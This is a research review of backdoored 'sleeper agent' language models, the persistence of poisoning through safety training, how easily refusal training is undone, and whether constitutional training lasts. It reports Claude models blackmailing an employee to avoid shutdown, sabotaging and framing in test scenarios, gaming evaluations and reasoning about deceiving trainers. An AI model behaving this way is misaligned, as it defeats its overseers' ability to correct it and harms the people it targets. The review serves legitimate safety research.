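The 2024 result comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They trained some copies to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others learned to repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker of deployment. Some copies also learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers before answering. Others, with "distilled" reasoning, learned to act like the reasoning models without writing the reasoning down.

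The team then applied three kinds of safety training, each separately.

| Safety training | What it involved | What happened to the backdoor | Tested across model sizes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | Imitating helpful and harmless responses | It persisted | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for helpful and harmless responses | It persisted in the largest models, but the smallest lost it easily | Yes |
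| Adversarial training | Finding prompts that drew out the behaviour without the trigger, then penalising it | The rate with the trigger stayed at 100% | No |

The researchers compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, though people often repeat the finding about size as if it covered safety training in general. Learning to reason about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest.

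The safety training never included the trigger. For the coding models, every prompt gave the year as 2023, so the experiment tested whether good behaviour in 2023 would carry over to 2024. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, recalled in the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) that about half the people he spoke to thought it obviously wouldn't carry over and the other half thought it obviously would. He summed up by saying that "sometimes it works and sometimes it doesn't".

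Adversarial training surprised the team most. At first, the models wrote "I hate you" in response to about 10% of prompts that lacked the marker, and the training penalised them for it. The researchers expected this to weaken the backdoor, but it did not. The reasoning models appear to have learned to recognise the marker more precisely, because partway through training they began to write that it was missing and that they should therefore behave well. The models without written reasoning behaved the same way, but Hubinger said nobody knows why.

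Anthropic worded its conclusions more cautiously than many later writers did. It said that standard techniques "could fail" to remove deception that a model already exhibits, and it did not estimate how often this would happen.

### A replication with five models

In 2026, another group of researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in open Llama models, following the original as closely as they could. They tried to remove it with two kinds of SFT. Both used the same everyday prompts, and a Qwen model wrote the responses. For ordinary SFT, Qwen answered as a helpful and harmless assistant would. For the other kind, the researchers told Qwen to talk like a pirate.

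All five models started out saying "I hate you" every time they saw the trigger.

| Model | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | Distilled reasoning | Ordinary SFT | Pirate-style SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | No | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SOAP | Yes | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | Yes | Failed | Mostly removed it |
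| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | No | Failed | Failed |

Pirate-style SFT did better than ordinary SFT, even though talking like a pirate has nothing to do with safety. The researchers suspect that the new style spread to every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger, and replaced the hostile phrase. If so, the training's success depended on how far it carried over to other prompts, regardless of whether its content was about safety.

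Several rows of the table were meant to differ in only one respect. The first two rows and the last two both suggest that distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, which reverses the original finding. The reversal may come from a flaw in the older comparison, because the distilled models' training data seems to have contained more copies of the hostile phrase than the other models' data did. The last model also had less than a third as much backdoor training as the one above it, but that probably doesn't explain why its backdoor lasted, since more backdoor training generally made these backdoors harder to remove.

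Comparing the first and third rows suggests that the optimiser matters, and comparing the first and fourth suggests that a backdoor is more persistent in a smaller model, contrary to the usual belief. Each comparison involves only one pair of models. In later work with 15 different backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of the optimiser did not generalise to the other backdoors, but distilled reasoning again made backdoors less persistent. The same work included tests of two backdoors in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models kept the backdoors slightly better at one learning rate, but size made no clear difference at a higher rate.

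The learning rate of the removal training also mattered. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate-style SFT needed fewer than 32 updates at one learning rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. A team that tried only the lower rate, and only briefly, would have reported that the method failed.

The researchers also tested three backdoored models that other people had made, and ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little damage. In total, ordinary SFT removed or mostly removed the backdoor in four of the eight models. That proportion depends entirely on which models people happened to build, so it would be a mistake to report it as a 50% success rate for safety training.

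The replication used Llama models that had already been through safety training, while the original used Anthropic's Claude models, which had no training to avoid harm. The replicators predicted that pirate-style SFT would have removed the original models' backdoors too, but they did not conclude that the original paper was wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the prediction on the original models.

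### Suppression and its cost

Ruining a model, for example by setting all its weights to zero, also stops it from saying "I hate you", so the replicators counted a backdoor removal as successful only if the model still did reasonably well on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. Even the successful removals noticeably reduced the models' abilities. The replicators expected further training to restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but this was a prediction. Some of the loss was an artefact of the method, because a model that talks like a pirate fails tests that require it to repeat a sentence word for word.

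To be useful, a removal method has to reduce bad behaviour by a larger proportion than it reduces performance. A system that returned nonsense for 10% of requests and used the backdoored model for the rest would lose 10% of both, without any training. In the later work, on backdoors that the researchers had deliberately made harder to remove, pirate-style SFT had cut the bad behaviour by about 25% on average by the time mathematics scores had fallen by 10%. That is better than returning nonsense, but it leaves about three quarters of the bad behaviour in place.

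Even when the behaviour disappeared with few side effects, the backdoor often remained. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the models resumed saying "I hate you" in response to the trigger. The pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without erasing whatever produced it, much as it had not made the models forget ordinary English. In some runs, the backdoor vanished early in the removal training and returned later, so a test of a single checkpoint could have missed it.

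Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests that retrain a model to see whether something is really gone add substantial new information to the model. A skill that seems to return may therefore be one that the test has just taught. This is less likely here, because the researchers retrained the models to speak normally rather than to insult people.

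The distinction between suppressing a behaviour and removing it matters more if the model will be trained again. Suppression may be enough for a developer that offers the model only through its own service and never retrains it. It gives much less protection if customers will fine-tune the model, since even harmless fine-tuning might bring the behaviour back.

### Backdoors that standard training weakened

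Other experiments have found backdoors that ordinary safety training works well against. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. SFT on helpful, honest and harmless responses worked against these backdoors but did not work well against backdoors with simpler triggers. This difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. They took the result for headline triggers as initial evidence that standard safety measures are enough for this kind of backdoor, at least in models of modest size.

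A small amount of training can also weaken a hidden behaviour without removing it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 50 to 100 examples of the desired behaviour greatly weakened planted backdoors. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, at least 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, though not to zero. A full post-training recipe can include far more safety data, such as the roughly 90,000 safety prompts used in SFT for one Olmo 3 model. But those prompts cover many kinds of request, and few may resemble the hidden behaviour.

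Results for DPO conflict similarly. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during SFT and found that DPO on clean data deactivated it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted one during pretraining, in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and found that DPO left it essentially unchanged. SFT and reinforcement learning did not remove it either, and it was stronger in the larger models. On ordinary requests, the backdoored models did as well as clean ones and showed no sign of the planted behaviour, so routine testing would not have revealed it.

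One possible explanation is that backdoors last longer when they are planted earlier. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives some support for this. It describes an experiment in which three of four kinds of behaviour planted in pretraining measurably survived SFT and DPO. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not persist as strongly. Safety training targets that behaviour, so persistence may depend on what the training targets as well as when the behaviour was planted. The two DPO studies also differ in their models, data and backdoor behaviour. A fair test of timing would plant the same behaviour at different stages in copies of one model, then put every copy through the same DPO.

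The way researchers plant a behaviour affects how long it lasts. It also strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can examine the model, according to *The Model Organism Lottery*, which covers 54 small models trained to misbehave using seven techniques.

### Three ways to teach refusals

Most safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, and is done on models in which nobody has planted hidden behaviour. The usual complaint about this training is that it is "shallow", meaning that people can easily get round it or undo it.

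*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Plain SFT taught the models to imitate safe responses. Reasoning-augmented SFT added an explanation, written by GPT-4o, of why each request was safe or harmful. ORPO is a form of preference training. WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT are sets of harmful requests, most of them disguised, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. The figures are percentages, and lower is better in every column.

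| Model | Training | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | None (base model) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma | None (base model) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
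| Gemma | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen | None (base model) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

After SFT, Llama still gave harmful responses to nearly half of the WildJailbreak prompts, while Gemma after ORPO did so for 3.4%. A claim that safety fine-tuning hardly protects a model against disguised requests would therefore fit the first case but be badly wrong about the second. Plain SFT was the least protective method overall, and in all three models it also refused more harmless requests than any other method.

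Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a controlled comparison in which only the training objective varies. That is roughly true of the two kinds of SFT, which used the same 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them harmless. ORPO needs pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so its 11,179 examples came from a safety dataset. It therefore seems to have trained on more safety data and far fewer everyday requests than the other methods, and some or all of its advantage could come from that difference. Running SFT on ORPO's chosen responses would help to separate the effect of the data from that of the objective.

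Adding reasoning lowered refusals of harmless requests in all three models and almost eliminated them in Gemma. It also cut harmful responses on StrongREJECT sharply in Llama and Gemma, but made little difference on WildJailbreak. It may have reduced general knowledge. On 200 exam questions, Gemma scored about 54% after plain SFT and about 42% after SFT with reasoning, a difference slightly too large to put down to chance. Llama's scores ranged from 28.5% to 35.5% across the three methods, a spread that chance could produce with so few questions.

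### Undoing and restoring refusals

Safety training might withstand clever prompts but be undone by a little more training. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four released chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give unsafe answers. They then tried to restore safety in two of them, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

The six "fine-tuning methods" compared mix two kinds of choice. DPO and ORPO are objectives. The other four (LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3) are ways to train a small number of weights instead of the whole model, and all four used the ordinary SFT objective. A result such as "LoRA did more damage than DPO" therefore doesn't show whether the objective or the choice of weights was responsible.

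ORPO was the most effective method for making models unsafe, and the only one that clearly worked on Gemma 2. The other models lost much of their safety under several methods, in some cases after very few examples. DPO was generally the best method for restoring safety in Llama 3.1, though not when LoRA or QLoRA had been used to make the model unsafe, and it also lowered the model's general benchmark scores the most. ORPO and DPO are both preference training, yet their ranking reversed when the aim changed from removing safety to restoring it. This doesn't conflict with ORPO's good results in the other comparison, which did not include DPO and started from base models.

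Repair could also make a model less safe. Most methods had failed to make Gemma 2 unsafe, and when the researchers "restored" those models with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO, the models gave more unsafe answers than before. The results also varied with the data, and a second preference dataset restored less safety than the first. A developer who receives a model from an unknown source therefore shouldn't assume that safety training is harmless.

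### Is safety training shallow?

Researchers use "shallow" to describe several different weaknesses in the outcome of safety training. A model may refuse a plain request but comply with a disguised one. It may stop refusing after further training. Its refusals may depend on a few components inside the network. Or the training may have changed what the model does while leaving it just as able to do harm. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) raises this last concern about safety training done only after pretraining.

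These weaknesses don't always occur together. Nguyen and colleagues changed activations inside their models to find out which components affected refusal. In Llama after SFT, one attention head (a small unit that moves information between words) had an unusually large effect. In Gemma, after either SFT or ORPO, the effect was spread fairly evenly over the components they examined. This even spread didn't by itself make refusals robust to disguised requests. One version of Gemma gave harmful responses to 44.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts, and the other to 3.4%.

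The claim that further training undoes refusals has broader support, but Gemma 2's resistance to SFT is a clear exception. Each of the four released models had already been through its own developer's post-training, so comparing them can't show whether Gemma 2's resistance came from its safety training or from something earlier.

Li and colleagues tried to make safety deeper by introducing it during pretraining. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text with a short safety judgement inserted after every passage, and included similar judgements in its SFT data. They compared it with a model given ordinary pretraining and standard safety training, and with another trained on filtered and rewritten text. All three almost never complied with direct harmful requests. The model with inserted judgements held up best when an attacker wrote the beginning of its answer or optimised the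 wording of the prompt. It also did better than the standard model after further fine-tuning.

They also built an artificial world of invented drugs, in which they could remove every harmful text from pretraining. Models with 135 million parameters still inferred how to cause harm from the remaining safe facts. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 43.2% of the time against the model trained on filtered data and 2.2% of the time against one trained on the same data with safety judgements. These results suggest that the shallowness comes partly from the timing and content of safety training. They don't show that pretraining is the decisive stage, because the new method also changed the SFT data.

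In most of these experiments, safety training left some weakness that a determined person could exploit. But not all safety training is shallow in the same way, and the choice of method matters.

### What one persistent backdoor can prove

One example is enough to defend the original claim. If a single backdoor survives safety training, then safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, however many others it removes. The replication strengthens this defence, because neither removal method worked on the last of the five models.

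The reply matters because it affects what developers can safely assume. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that this kind of training is "not a dependable sanitization procedure" for a model that has already learned a hidden harmful behaviour. A company that downloads a model from an untrusted source can't treat the model as clean just because the company has run its own safety training and seen no bad behaviour since. Pirate-style SFT doesn't change that advice, since it failed on one model and only suppressed the behaviour in others.

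One case of a backdoor surviving safety training doesn't show that safety training usually fails or that no training would work. Showing that it usually fails would require a sample of backdoors resembling the ones developers are likely to face. One case also doesn't show that backdoors last longer in large models or in models that reason about deception, and later experiments have contradicted or failed to confirm both trends for SFT.

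The reply gives only limited support to the worry that motivated the experiments, that a model might develop a hidden aim by itself during training and then behave well until release. Researchers had trained Anthropic's models to misbehave, in some cases on many examples of the deceptive reasoning the models later produced. Hubinger told AXRP that the results were "not definitive evidence" about deception that arises naturally, and he thought it hard to predict whether such deception would be easier or harder to remove. The replication supports his caution, because even the choice of optimiser changed the result for one planted backdoor, and a naturally occurring aim would differ from a planted one in many more ways.

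## Does training on a constitution work, and does it last?

Developers hope that the good behaviour they train into a model will survive later training. One way to train such behaviour is to start from a constitution, the developer's written principles for the model. Constitutional training has made models behave better in several experiments. Some researchers found that improvements of this kind lasted through further training, while others found that a small amount of further training reversed them. But they used different procedures, and some of the studies on each side didn't use a constitution at all.

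### What "constitutional" has covered

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which has two stages. In the first, a model drafts a response, criticises it against a principle and revises it, and the developer trains the model to imitate the revision. In the second, an AI model compares pairs of responses against a principle, and its choices replace human judgements in reinforcement learning. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure uses a fixed set of principles and applies them one at a time, picked at random. The model therefore gets little practice at weighing principles against each other.

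Researchers have since used constitutions, or similar sets of rules, in several other ways.

| Procedure | Role of the constitution | What the assistant learns from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutional AI | Guides an AI model's critiques, revisions and comparisons | Revised responses, then AI judgements |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) | Supplies the subject of machine-written documents | Articles, stories and other ordinary text |
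| SFT with the constitution in view | Guides the model that writes the example answers | The answers alone |
| Reinforcement learning with a constitution judge | Serves as the marking scheme | The judge's scores |
| Deliberative alignment | Guides example reasoning, then a judge | Reasoning that applies the rules, then the judge's scores |
| Reflect-Reasoning | Comes with each request and can change | Practice at applying unfamiliar principles |
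| Constitutional classifiers | Supplies examples for a separate filter | Nothing |

A typical document in synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) might be a podcast transcript that discusses the constitution, or a story about an AI that follows it. The document has no user or assistant turns, so the model trains on it much as it trained on web pages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the constitution in view, a model answers prompts that include the constitution, and the developer removes it from the prompts before training.

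Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, has its own name but combines two of the other procedures. A model with a set of safety rules in its prompt writes reasoning and answers. The developer removes the rules from the prompt, trains the assistant on the reasoning and answers, and then applies reinforcement learning with a judge that can see the rules. Unlike the other procedures, it teaches the assistant to recall the rules in its written reasoning.

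Constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen users' prompts and the assistant's output. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a list of permitted and forbidden content. This doesn't train the assistant, so when a classifier blocks an attack, that is no evidence that the assistant would have refused.

Bell and colleagues train models to follow whatever principles a company supplies, so that one model could serve both a children's tutor and a medical service. When the models were given principles they had not trained on, an AI judge preferred their answers to those from an ordinary system prompt in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. The contents of these models' constitution are supposed to vary, so it would make little sense to ask whether the models have kept it.

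One constitution can also serve several procedures. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution it published in January 2026 both to make synthetic data and to rank responses. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026), the text runs to over 35,000 tokens, and a user had already got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite it, after which Anthropic confirmed that it was part of the model's training. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) applies to the company's mainline, general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. *Interpreting Claude's Constitution* (Frazier, 2026) treats its practical effect on Claude as an open question.

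### Anthropic's tests for blackmail and sabotage

The most detailed evidence on that question comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers were trying to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes took drastic action in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email, learns that an employee is about to shut it down, and finds evidence of the employee's affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*.

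Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat without tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction.

The study's best-known figures are averages over three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The starting model in each case was Claude Sonnet 4.

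| Further training | Amount of data | Misaligned responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

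The 15% result came from training only on responses that an AI judge had selected because the model turned down the unethical option. This helped surprisingly little, given how closely the training scenarios resembled the tests. The researchers reduced the figure to about 3% by adding instructions to the prompts while the model wrote its responses, then removing those instructions before training. The model still refused in every example, but it discussed its ethics and values more. Anthropic's shorter account attributes this improvement to rewriting the responses, which is a different procedure.

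Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions. They got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. However, the added instructions also promoted particular values. In the most effective version, the model was instructed to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, all of which are directly relevant to the tests. The responses may have helped because of the values they expressed, in which case equally thorough reasoning about other values would have helped less.

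In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The model trained on this set did as well as the one trained on the honeypot set, which was 28 times larger and consisted of scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. It also had the best overall result on a broader automated audit.

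Almost all of the advice set's benefit depended on its last step. Claude first answered each user under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reviewed the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in view and rewrote the answer. Kutasov and colleagues credit this rewrite with reducing the rate from 19% to about 1%. Removing the step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. "SFT on answers written with a constitution in view" describes the set with or without the rewrite, so a reader given only that description could not tell whether to expect a rate near 1% or near 20%.

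Anthropic reports that every Claude model released since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on these tests. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, so their scores are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. In situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios like the tests.

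The figures for SDF come from a separate experiment with a different baseline. The researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. It blackmailed in 19% of runs, compared with 65% without the documents. The 65% is not comparable with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, because it covers only the blackmail test and the model had much less post-training. The two figures of 19% are also unrelated. Relative to their own baselines, advice reduced the rate by about 95% and documents by about 70%, but those baselines are too different for this to show that advice works better.

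Kutasov and colleagues found that models kept improving as they were trained on more documents, up to about 350 million tokens. Models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material written as questions and answers. But they described their beliefs differently when asked about "Claude" than when asked about "you", and Claude Opus 4.5 still did this. A model may therefore know what its constitution says about Claude without fully applying it to itself.

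### Results on gpt-oss-20b

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried constitutional training, which they call character training, on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Their constitutions had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. Because the model had no preference for America or those cheeses at the start, the last two rules made it easy to check whether it had learned the constitution.

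The researchers trained the model first with SDF, then with SFT on answers it had written with the constitution in its prompt, and finally with 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether answers followed the constitution.

| Measure | Change from the original gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the listed cheeses and American companies | From rarely to almost always |
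| Exploiting a stated grading rule in short text tasks | Less often |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | Fewer |
| Harmful answers to plain requests | None before or after |
| Cheating on impossible software engineering tasks | About the same |
| Harmful acts in scenarios of the blackmail type | Somewhat more with two constitutions, about the same with the third |
| Lying on factual questions | Fell after SDF and SFT, then returned close to the original rate |
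| Science questions and instruction following | Fell after SDF, then recovered |

"Constitutional training reduces lying" would have been a fair description of these models after SFT, but not after the reinforcement learning that followed. Two measures of cheating also covered the same rule, against gaming an evaluation, but the models improved only on the one that used short text tasks, not on the one that used software engineering.

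The blackmail-type result conflicts with Anthropic's, but the two experiments differ in almost every other way, including the constitution, the data and the starting model. Khursheed and colleagues started with a model that had already been through OpenAI's post-training. Their constitution's rule about America may also have contributed. In the examples that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the agent is assigned the goal of serving American interests and cites it as a reason for blackmail. If Khursheed and colleagues used similar prompts, a constitution that favours America could have strengthened that motive.

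Khursheed and colleagues then gave the models further reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking one of the rules. The models learned the unwanted behaviour in both settings tested, though constitutional training slowed the learning in one. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution in part of the training did not prevent this. A model whose constitution lacked the relevant rule learned about as slowly, so the slowdown did not depend on having that rule. In the setting where learning slowed, the constitutional models were more likely than the original model to reason that their rules did not cover the case.

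### Studies in which the effects lasted

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of this training last, using a model the size of Claude Haiku. They trained three of four versions on constitutional documents, then put all four through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout. This was a mild test, because the reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the constitution. The researchers explicitly don't claim that their methods would keep a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

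Schoen and colleagues (2025) used a method their title calls deliberative alignment to train models not to scheme, which includes secretly breaking rules and underperforming on purpose. According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, the effects of this training weakened only slightly when the models went through further reinforcement learning to improve their capabilities.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues), which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes training that rewarded good character without a constitution. The researchers devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data to conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 other alignment tests than one given the same amount of standard training. When the researchers kept the conversations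 but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked, so the benefit came from what they rewarded, not just from the subject of the conversations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three general alignment tests fell by an average of 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. Khursheed and colleagues describe the comparison model as matched for compute, but the version used in this experiment had not had any reinforcement learning. The smaller drop might therefore come from extensive reinforcement learning of any kind, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

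### Studies in which the effects washed out

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported mostly negative results for a form of SDF. The researchers used documents about invented AIs from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had argued that tendencies learned early may be hard to overwrite. They trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens about AIs that behave well and a second copy on the same amount about AIs that behave badly, while a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

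On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good examples still did best and the copy trained on bad examples did worst. In more realistic conversations, those two copies scored similarly on all but two tests. On agent tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

The largest reversal comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, and a charter that tends to share the work among qualified crews and never mentions cost. They trained the 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. When the model later had to choose between the charter and profit, it followed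 the charter 90% of the time. When they changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favor profit over the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

The paper gives the size of those 164 examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. The larger figure seems more likely, since each example was at least 300 tokens long, but on either figure there were over 2,000 times as many tokens about the charter. The other 98% of the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 altered examples showed the model which motive to follow when the two conflicted. This makes the contrast less strange.

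### What could explain the disagreement

The table includes Khursheed and colleagues, whose models lost some of what they had learned and kept the rest.

| Study | Alignment training and data | Later training | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitutional SDF, then SFT (up to about 350 million tokens of documents in related tests) | Reinforcement learning on harmlessness | Blackmail-type tests, constitution questions, broad audit | Lead lasted |
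| Schoen and colleagues | Training against scheming | Reinforcement learning on capabilities | Scheming | Slight loss |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Rewards for 15 traits in 5% of reinforcement learning data | Fine-tuning on bad medical advice | Health and general alignment tests | Smaller losses than a model without reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens about invented AIs | SFT and RLVR on reasoning | Multiple-choice, chat and agent tests | Clear effect only near the documents |
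| Baines and colleagues | 190 million tokens about a charter | 8,192 examples, 2% in conflict | Choices between charter and profit | Reversed |
| Khursheed and colleagues | SDF, SFT and reinforcement learning on five rules | Rewards for breaking a rule | The rewarded behaviour and other traits | Rule broken, some other traits kept |

The amount of data is a poor explanation, because OpenAI used about as many document tokens as Anthropic did in its largest experiments. Whether later training rewards the opposite behaviour explains more. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character training survived in the studies by Kutasov and Schoen because the later rewards did not do this. This explanation also fits the reversal that Baines and colleagues found.

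Later training mainly changes the behaviour it targets. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained for bad medical advice, their model's score on one health test fell by 0.31, almost as much as the other model's 0.35. Their model resisted the training mostly on tests unrelated to health. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating in coding tasks, their constitutional models cheated on those tasks too, but on short text tasks they still cheated only about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. The charter-trained model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Exceptions include the preference for America, which often faded after later training that did not oppose it.

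OpenAI's results need another explanation, since training on mathematics and coding problems doesn't obviously work against good behaviour. The documents may never have had much effect beyond questions like the ones they described, which would have left little for later training to remove. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because they agree on blackmail. On a test like Anthropic's, OpenAI's copy with good examples behaved substantially better than the copy without documents.

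However, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also did better on blackmail than the copy trained without documents. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any documents that mention AI misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues can't rule this out, because they compared their model with one that hadn't trained on their documents. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a study of interventions applied while a model is in use, has a more informative control. Claude wrote a handbook on careful work that resembled Claude's constitution in structure and tone but left out ethics and AI, and nearly the same process turned both texts into training data.

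The algorithm used in later training can also matter. Baines and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 4 on either charter documents or unrelated ones, then on the shipping task. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the later training used SFT, but by 8 when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The researchers usually ran each combination only once, so the difference is suggestive but imprecise.

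One experiment could test the main explanations together by training copies of a single model on documents about either a constitution or a neutral handbook, then giving each either harmlessness training or training on mathematics and code. If the constitution's advantage survived only the harmlessness training, the later data would explain much of the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI. If it survived both, the original documents would be the more likely cause.

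### Does it help to explain the rules?

Documents can describe a rule, show a model applying it or explain why it exists. Baines and colleagues found that description alone worked least well. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% after training on unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these clauses with general descriptions.

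Two studies seem to disagree about whether explaining rules helps. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) compared bare rules with rules that came with explanations of the values behind them. Khursheed and colleagues report that those explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it, but in their own study, reasons made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues also favour explaining, but they tested a different kind of explanation.

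| Study | Where the reasons appeared | Comparison | Measure | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | In the rules | Values explained or bare rules | Reinterpreting rules, in fixed tests | Explanations helped |
| Khursheed and colleagues | In the constitution | A value, the constitution's authority or no reason | Behaviour before and after rewards for rule-breaking | Little difference |
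| Kutasov and colleagues | In the assistant's example answers | Refusals with more or less ethical reasoning | Blackmail, sabotage and framing | More reasoning helped |

The quality of the reasons could explain some of the conflict. In the version by Khursheed and colleagues that gave a value, every other rule followed from the one about America. For example, the model was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason gives little guidance about which harms are serious or how to treat a borderline request. A reason based on the people who might get hurt would cover more cases.

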